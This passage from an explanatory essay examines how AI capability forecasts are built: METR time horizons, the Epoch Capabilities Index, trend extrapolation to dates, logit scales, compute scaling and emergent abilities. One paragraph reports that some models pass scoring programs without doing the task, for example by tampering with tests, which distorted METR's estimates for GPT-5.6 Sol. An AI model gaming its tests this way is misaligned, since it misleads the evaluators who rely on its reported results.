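1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours.) Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
2. The model attempts every task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight attempts per task for the earlier measurements, and METR now makes six.
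3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve gives the chance of success for each task length, with length on a logarithmic scale, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to 16.
4. The time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%.

If *t* is the length of a task and *H* is the 50% time horizon, the curve can be written as

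P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where a larger *k* means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with *H* = 8 hours and *k* = 1. Its predicted success rate is 80% on two-hour tasks, 67% at four hours, 50% at eight, 33% at 16 and 20% at 32. Its 80% time horizon is therefore two hours.

The method depends on human time being a good guide to a task's difficulty. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. But success rates fall fairly slowly as tasks get longer, so small errors in those rates cause large errors in the time horizon. If the invented model had succeeded on 60% of the eight-hour tasks instead of 50%, through luck or a few faulty tasks, its measured time horizon would have been 12 hours.

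### Where the time horizon breaks down

Such errors matter most where METR has few tasks. Most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model solves most of those, its curve would fall to 50% somewhere among a handful of very long tasks, or beyond all of them.

That had already happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon METR put at about 12 hours in early March 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, does not take the 12 hours literally and gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take more than 14 months.

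She adds that METR more often had to guess the human times for the long tasks. The reason is probably cost. To get three successful times for a forty-hour task, METR must pay for at least 120 hours of skilled work, plus the hours of everyone who gives up. Leaving the people who give up out of the mean also biases it, since they would probably have needed the longest.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the curve-fitting that keeps estimates from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to a little over a month of progress at the same pace. This is small compared with Cotra's interval, but it changed the published figures even though nobody had retested the models.

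Cheating was a much bigger problem. Some models satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests. In June 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs with cheating. The lowest value must come from counting those runs as failures, the highest from counting them as successes, and the middle one from leaving them out.

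| 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Doublings above 11.3 hours | Months of progress, at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 71 hours | 2.7 | about 11 |
| over 270 hours | over 4.6 | over 18 |

None of the treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't, but it seems more likely to cheat when it is stuck. METR did not consider the figures robust, and the two larger ones are far above its 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. A forecast of a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of June would have been right under two of the scorings and wrong under the third.

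METR has since extended its tasks. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update includes the words "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about one working week. This figure is third-hand, so METR would be a better source for judging a forecast. The longer tasks allow the test to measure higher levels of ability, but Newsroom America describes their human times as estimates, so measured times may well remain scarce.

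### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would apply only to the kind of task in METR's set. The original study rated how "messy" its tasks were on a scale from 0 to 16, with points for features that make real work awkward. Second Thoughts quotes an average score of 3.2 for HCAST and RE-Bench, with no task above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's results were fairly consistent across the messiness levels it tested, but those levels were all in the lower half of the scale.

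The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's researchers rated none of the designs as useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real tasks from its own research on their own, for two bands of task length. These estimates make it possible to try METR's method on ordinary work. The last two rows of the following table come from drawing METR's type of curve through the middle of each band.

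| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% values extend it to tasks much shorter than any in either band. Still, October's 16 minutes agrees with Naam's figure for OpenAI, although his includes an adjustment. The 50% length more than doubled in seven months, much as it might have on METR's tasks, but the 80% length hardly changed. Naam bases his claim of slow real-world progress on 80% success, but someone using 50% success in the same data could just as correctly report rapid progress. A forecaster who has seen only METR's chart would not expect this difference, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar on METR's own tasks.

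An average over "research tasks" also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A *capability index* gives each model a single score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, in work that Google DeepMind funded. They assume that the score of a model on a benchmark is

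score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the score is 50%. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of *H* as capability and the logarithm of *t* as difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty and capability together from the scores alone.

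They can do this because some models have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose two models have capabilities of 1.60 and 2.65, the values that Ho and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with *D* = 1.60 and *α* = 3, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 would score 96%. On a harder one with *D* = 2.65 and the same *α*, they would score 4% and 50%. A third model that was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 40% must have a capability of about 2.5, which implies a score of roughly 94% on the easier one. With enough overlaps, a computer can search for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. The example also shows why saturated benchmarks contribute so little, since the third model trails GPT-5 by ten points on the harder benchmark but by only two on the easier one.

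Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The equation does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its *α* to 1. Epoch AI then rescales the results for publication, which is why the ECI has values around 160.

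The method assumes that one number can describe what a model is able to do. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false as it stands, but defend it as the simplest version to try first. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their statistical model accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Its errors follow recognisable patterns. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

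The model with the highest overall score may not lead in a particular field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, where Fable scores 167. A forecaster interested in automated programming would have picked the wrong leader from the overall index.

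Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses, and the equation has no term for the harness, so a better harness raises the model's estimated capability. The newest benchmarks also have few good scores, which Ho and colleagues think leads to overestimates of their difficulty.

As a check, they compared their capability values with METR's time horizons. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their formula *H* = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58) converts capability *C* into a time horizon *H* in minutes. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, while METR measured two hours and 17 minutes. A difference of 0.2 units in capability doubles the time horizon, and the ten best models at the time lay within about 0.2 units of each other. Single benchmarks usually predicted time horizons less accurately than the index did. Predictions from SWE-bench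 Verified were less accurate than guessing the average time horizon for every model.

A higher score on Epoch AI's index does not guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks and the standard come from one small organisation, and a model can improve a great deal before it meets such a standard.

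*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that claims such as "progress is speeding up" need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. On Epoch AI's index, equal steps are equal changes in a model's odds of success on a given benchmark. On METR's scale, they are equal multiples of human working time. Both conventions are reasonable, and the close relationship between them is reassuring, but progress that looks steady under one convention could appear to speed up under another.

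Costa gives an example of how much the choice of scale matters. He compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With scores in percentages, a one-point gain on MMLU went with a 1.3-point gain on MMLU-Pro. When he converted the scores to log-odds, as an index like Epoch AI's does, the ratio of the gains was almost exactly one. With logarithms of the scores, it was nearly two.

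### Costa's audit of the public record

Predicting ability from computing power requires models with public figures for both. Costa collected 62 AI systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. He found an estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) for 43 of them and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven had both.

All 35 open-weight systems, whose developers let anyone download the trained model, had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Companies decide what to disclose, so a forecaster cannot treat the values as missing at random. The seven systems with both figures are also mostly from the same period, and a smooth line through them would not show whether compute, better methods or better harnesses caused the improvement.

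Costa also found that METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative records, or 73%. A flaw in METR's tasks or procedures would affect all 52, so they amount to much less than 52 separate confirmations. The percentage probably overstates the dependence on METR, though, because Costa seems to have counted each of the 26 systems twice, once at 50% success and once at 80%. If he had counted each once, METR's share would be 26 of 45, or 58%. Costa had also chosen his systems with a study of compute and time horizons in mind, whereas Ho and colleagues found more than a thousand scores on 38 benchmarks.

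His comparison of METR's two task suites has the most direct bearing on forecasts. Seven models have time horizons on both Time Horizon 1.0, from March 2025, and its successor, Time Horizon 1.1. Costa fitted a line relating the logarithms of the new horizons to those of the old ones and found a slope of 1.206. The slope would be 1 if the new suite made every horizon longer or shorter by the same factor. With a slope of 1.206, two models whose horizons differ by a factor of 32 on the old suite would differ by a factor of about 65 on the new one. Changing the suite therefore makes growth look about a fifth faster for the same models.

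Seven models are too few to establish the size of this effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so its lower end is close to no effect, and Costa calculates that it would take about 31 shared models to detect a 10% departure reliably. The slope is also not evidence of which suite is more accurate. The new suite has more long tasks, which should make it the better guide to recent models. But a forecaster who combines old and new values without checking how they relate could mistake part of the difference between the suites for an acceleration.

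The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa says his sample doesn't cover every system, so his percentages describe only those he chose. The companies may have much fuller private records, but outside forecasters can't use them.

### What imperfect measures can still support

METR and Epoch AI have a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that a measure can be wrong about amounts and still rank models correctly. Ho and colleagues' ranking broadly matches the experience of people who use the models, and Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's hacking test however the results are counted. The AI Futures Project knew the weaknesses of METR's time horizon but still called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Most of the alternatives saturate sooner.

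A biased measure can also give the right trend. Suppose METR's tasks make models look 33 times as capable as they are on real work, which is Naam's figure for OpenAI. If the factor stays at 33, ability on real work grows at the same exponential rate but lags by five doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, at different absolute levels, as a constant factor would produce.

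The reply fails if the factor changes, and there are reasons to think it does. Companies train models most easily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and benchmarks consist largely of such problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on less checkable work may not have sped up as much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned, for the same reason, that Anthropic's internal index could exaggerate the real improvement in the company's models. Naam claims that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. OpenAI's figures support his claim at 80% success but provide little support for it at 50%.

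Repeated tests of the same models would settle some of this. Costa recommends a fixed panel of open-weight models that testers rerun whenever a benchmark, harness or scorer changes. Anyone can keep a copy of such a model, so no company can alter or withdraw it, and any change in its score must come from the test. Testers could then subtract that change from the newest models' scores before anyone fits a trend to them. The panel would have to include some fairly strong models, since a model that fails every long task is no help in checking those tasks.

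## Turning a trend into a date

A forecaster with a trend she trusts can turn it into a date with one line of arithmetic. If a quantity grows exponentially, then

date reached = start date + doubling time × log₂(threshold / present value)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the present value. A threshold eight times the present value is three doublings away, so at four months per doubling it is a year away.

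Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is about 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
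| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

All six dates are illustrations, and the doubling times come from different measures and periods. METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for models since 2019. Four months is a round figure for recent progress. Newsroom America reports this figure for METR's earlier chart, and the capability index of Ho and colleagues grows at about the same rate when converted into time horizons.

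The dates also apply only to tasks like METR's. Second Thoughts compares AI progress to falling production costs. Wind turbines get cheaper more slowly than transistors, and AI may likewise improve more slowly at some kinds of work than at others. A forecast for each kind would then need its own current value and doubling time.

The unit of a forecast can also be misread. Ho and colleagues extended their index to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4, which their formula converts into some 1,900 hours, nearly a working year. They report this as 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Seventeen 40-hour weeks would be only 680 hours, so they presumably counted weeks round the clock, and a reader who assumed working weeks would be wrong by two doublings.

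An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more when the threshold is further away. The fastest and slowest dates in the table are 13 months apart for the working month and 26 months apart for the working year, which is about twice as many doublings away. An error in the present value moves every date by the same amount. At four months per doubling, METR's wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spreads the date for any threshold over more than 14 months. The two uncertainties are therefore about equally large for the working month, but the doubling time matters much more for the working year.

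The formula can be roughly checked against a nearer threshold, a working week of 40 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, it gives a date of July 2026, September 2026 or January 2027, depending on the doubling time. GPT-6 Astra, which according to Faisal can do tasks of about a working week, came out in September 2026. That fits the four-month doubling time, but the evidence is third-hand, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

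### Which years to fit

METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting years when it introduced its Time Horizon 1.1 task suite.

| Models released since | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the new suite, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time. (The new suite's figure for 2019 reuses old measurements of the earliest models.) The new tasks also lowered METR's estimates for GPT-4 and raised them for GPT-5, so with a fit from 2024, changing the suite alone moves the working-year date by five months.

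In early 2025, forecasters had to choose which year to start the trend from, and starting earlier produced forecasts that were too slow. Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025. Doubling every seven months from there gives 2.6 hours by the release of Opus 4.6, and doubling every four months gives six hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the low end of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is about twice what the longer record implied. Todd says his own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and turned out too slow.

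Despite that success, the shortest record isn't necessarily the best guide, because a few unusual models or a one-off improvement can dominate it. The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

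This could have inflated the fit from 2024, because GPT-4o, a leading model of that year, had a time horizon of about five minutes, and its successors gained more than two doublings easily. But growth stayed fast after the easy stretch. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, so the easy stretch cannot account for most of the recent pace.

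Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If all the models shared an error of that size, the forecast date would shift by almost five months, assuming time horizons double every four months.

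ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, their times would understate how long an ordinary professional needs, most of all on long tasks, and the trend METR reports would be slower than the real one.

### The starting value and the success rate

In March 2026 METR (2026) examined how its modelling choices affect the time horizons, with Opus 4.6 as the main example. If METR had used only its private tasks, the model's 50% time horizon would have been 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 11 hours 59 minutes. At four months per doubling, that difference makes every date in the first table three months later. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at the few public tasks that made the difference.

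Because of the shape of the fitted curve, better results can also lead to a later date. METR fits a curve on which a capable model almost never fails a very short task. Real models sometimes do, and those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The improved results would therefore have produced a later date for the working month at 50% success and an earlier one at 80%.

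Requiring 80% success instead of 50% usually makes the forecast date considerably later. Anthropic's Mythos preview had an 80% time horizon of about three hours in spring 2026. Reaching a horizon of one working month would take 5.7 more doublings. At four months per doubling, that gives March 2028, ten months later than the date for 50% success.

This calculation assumes that the 50% and 80% time horizons double at the same rate. METR found some support for that. Of the curves it tried, the one that best predicted held-out results used a single slope for all models, which makes the 80% time horizon a constant fraction of the 50% one. On OpenAI's own research tasks, however, the task length at 80% success hardly grew between March and October 2026. If real work follows that pattern, 80% reliability could arrive much later than METR's trend implies.

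### Whether the trend has broken

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the pace of progress by fitting two straight lines to the capabilities of the best models, with the date where the lines meet estimated as part of the fit. The estimated date was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, almost twice as fast. Under their formula for converting capability into time horizons, these rates correspond to time horizons doubling every 6.4 months before the break and every 3.3 months after it.

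They also tested what a forecaster would have predicted from the data available at the start of September 2024. A straight line fitted to the earlier models predicted slightly too little progress for the following year. They attribute this to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first of these that September, and they admit that they chose the least favourable moment for the test. But the break in the fitted lines came several months earlier, so reasoning models may not fully explain the error.

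The method often finds breaks that aren't there. When Ho and colleagues ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported a break in 38% of cases on average. The 2024 break is more convincing than that rate suggests, because METR's time horizons also show faster growth from about the same time. But the two measures cover many of the same models, so neither fully confirms the other.

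A second break in the trend may have come in October 2025. Infobae reports that Anthropic's internal index has since risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look more impressive. Zvi concedes that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that reading out.

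The difference between a one-time jump and a lasting change in pace matters most for distant thresholds. Suppose the working-year threshold is 7.4 doublings away and each doubling takes four months. A jump worth one doubling would bring that threshold, and any other the models have yet to reach, forward by four months. A lasting doubling of the pace would bring the working-year threshold forward by almost 15 months.

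Two or three new models are rarely enough to tell these cases apart. Opus 4.6's time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact because the confidence interval was so wide. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Faisal, citing The Information, gives the newest doubling time for METR's chart as 3.6 months. If the time horizon had started growing twice as fast in October 2025, the doubling time should be nearer two months, although a fit over several years would be slow to reflect such a recent change.

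### Growth that speeds up or slows down

Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic chart means assuming exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. METR compared an exponential curve with linear growth and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than either. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling off. Without one, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

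But a constant doubling time can fit past data well even if the true doubling time is slowly changing. The table below compares three cases in which the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | March 2027 | November 2027 |
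| The same time | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 10% more time than the last | July 2027 | June 2029 |

The bend changes the working-month date by about two months either way, too little to detect with time horizons as noisy as METR's. It changes the working-year date by eight months in one direction and eleven in the other. With the shrinking doubling times, the formula also gives an infinite time horizon by June 2029. A forecaster might accept this if she thinks an AI able to do any year-long task could do a task of any length, but her forecast then depends on that argument instead of a measured trend.

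*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that disagreement over this bend leads to vastly different predictions. The three also doubt that any time horizon, however long, marks the point at which AI could replace programmers. They therefore chose a quantity with a clearer threshold, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Their threshold is an "Automated Coder", AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

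Their simplest version applies the same formula to uplift minus one, so that "no speed-up" counts as zero. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

The threshold is clearer than it is for a time horizon, but the present value is less certain. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks are too low because people who expected much help from AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 in an internal survey, and they may well have overestimated it. With the other two numbers unchanged, the forecast date is May 2029 for a present uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4.

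### Scores that stop at 100%

A percentage score can't keep doubling. Forecasters therefore convert it into log-odds, also called the *logit*:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The logit of a score is zero at 50%, falls without limit as the score approaches 0%, and rises without limit as it approaches 100%. Ho and colleagues assume that steady growth in ability produces an S-shaped curve of scores on each benchmark. If so, the logit of the score grows in a straight line.

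| Change in score | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.81 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.75 |

On the logit scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he didn't appreciate this. If a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, another step of the same size on the logit scale takes it to almost 8%, and the one after that to about 15%. Someone who sees the first rise may expect only another two points in the next six months.

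Near 100%, the same logit scale gives later dates than a percentage scale does. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A straight line through either the percentages or their logits reaches 80% in August 2027. The line through the percentages then passes 100%, which is impossible, around March 2028, while the line through the logits reaches 90% only in February 2028 and 99% in June 2029. The choice of scale therefore matters to users who need to know when agents will be highly reliable.

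Two observations are still very few. OpenAI's agents improved even faster, in logits, on tasks of four to eight hours. If both lines continued, then from about December 2027 the agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which is hard to believe.

The logit scale also needs the right end points. Ho and colleagues point out that random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and that errors in a benchmark can cap the score below 100%. If faulty tests on SWE-bench Verified limit an honest programmer to 84%, a model scoring 80% already has 95% of the achievable score, and a forecast of further steady gains will be wrong however good the next model is. A score of zero has no logit, and a model that solves none of 50 problems could be close to solving its first or years away from it.

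### Forecasting from compute

The methods so far extrapolate from past results over time. Another approach forecasts the inputs to AI, mainly training compute, and uses them to predict results. Sarma and colleagues count compute among the inputs with predictive value because it depends on hardware economics and investment that others can observe, and because its relation to performance has been fairly regular.

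The method has two stages. The first predicts a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of unseen text. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as compute *C* increases:

loss = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^−*b*

where *L*₀ is the part that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* come from smaller models. The second stage predicts a benchmark score from the loss, or skips the loss and predicts the score from compute directly.

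OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known success. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group that OpenAI displayed and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. On another test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise.

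Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, tested the approach on public data from eleven families of models. He predicted the scores of larger models from those with a tenth of the compute or less. His predictions missed the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, by 6 percentage points on average, and missed scores on individual tasks by 18. Scores on different tasks jump at different times, so averaging smooths out the jumps. This doesn't help a forecaster who needs to predict one dangerous ability.

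Agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, are harder still to forecast because their results depend on the harness as well as the model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods on past results from 38 models. Some predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability. For their published forecasts, they used release date rather than compute to predict a rating based on people's preferences between models' answers, then used that rating to predict benchmark scores.

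Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and that agents with a simple, general-purpose harness would score 54%. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the leading models were scoring above 70% with a minimal harness on the benchmark's own leaderboard. The forecast for the best agents was therefore about six points too high, and the one for agents with a simple harness was at least 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because their method left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer when answering. They apparently also expected a good harness to matter more than it did. Given the benchmark's faulty tests, 87% may have been out of reach for a model that hadn't seen the answers.

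Forecasts based on compute are most useful for estimating what would happen if the inputs changed. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better methods would provide about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed fixed. At 0.55 units a year, time horizons double every four months. At 0.3, they double every seven and a half months. If compute had stopped growing in February 2026, the forecast date for a working-year time horizon would move from July 2028 to about September 2030. Extrapolating time horizons by date alone can't show this effect, because compute grew throughout the years the trend is based on.

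The 0.3 is rough because it depends on three families of Meta's Llama models, and the implied yearly saving in compute from better methods ranges from nothing to a factor of 50. It also holds only if better methods would keep coming at the same rate, although researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to them.

A forecast based on compute can also miss faster progress that has another cause. According to Infobae, METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025, and attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A forecaster who had known exactly how much compute Anthropic had would still have predicted too little progress.

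### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Both approaches fail if an ability is absent in every existing model and then appears suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases that looked like this. Small models did no better than chance on tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, but scores rose steeply beyond a certain model size. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

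Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit unless every digit is right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved gradually. When they tested on more problems, small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. In a widely used collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent sudden improvements occurred under two scoring rules, one all-or-nothing and the other with a similarly sharp cut-off.

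Steady progress can look like a leap. Suppose, for example, that a task has 30 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 2.5% | 47% |
| 1.25% | 69% |

A tester who gave each model a dozen attempts would probably see no successes from the first two models and then a rapid rise. The sudden jump in success on AISI's hacking test may have the same explanation. Records of how far the failed runs got might have shown a trend.

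This explanation doesn't fully settle the matter in the sceptics' favour. The owner of a hacked network cares whether the attacker got in, not how many steps he completed, and by that measure the change is abrupt. Partial credit helps a forecaster only if she chooses the right measure in advance, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs after the larger models existed, when they could see which scoring rules made the curve smooth. And for a task such as finding a promising research question, nobody has a convincing list of steps to score.

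When a task gives no partial credit, forecasters can sometimes measure progress by giving models more attempts. A model with a 0.1% chance of success will probably succeed at least once in a few thousand tries, and forecasters can track how that rate rises from one model to the next. OpenAI did much the same for GPT-4 when it extrapolated earlier models' small success rates on individual programming problems. It could do this only for problems those models sometimes solved, and it made no forecast for the 15 hardest.

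## Why short-range forecasts are easier to check

Suppose two forecasters gave an event chances of 70% and 95%, and it happened. Both leaned the right way, but they shouldn't get the same grade. A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability forecast once people know the outcome. The most widely used is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the forecaster's probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

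The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best average score by giving their honest probability. If the real chance of an event is *p*, a forecast of *f* scores on average

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecast of 90% averages 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. A forecast of 60% averages 0.22. Because that ten-point error adds only 0.01 to the average score, detecting it takes a great many questions.

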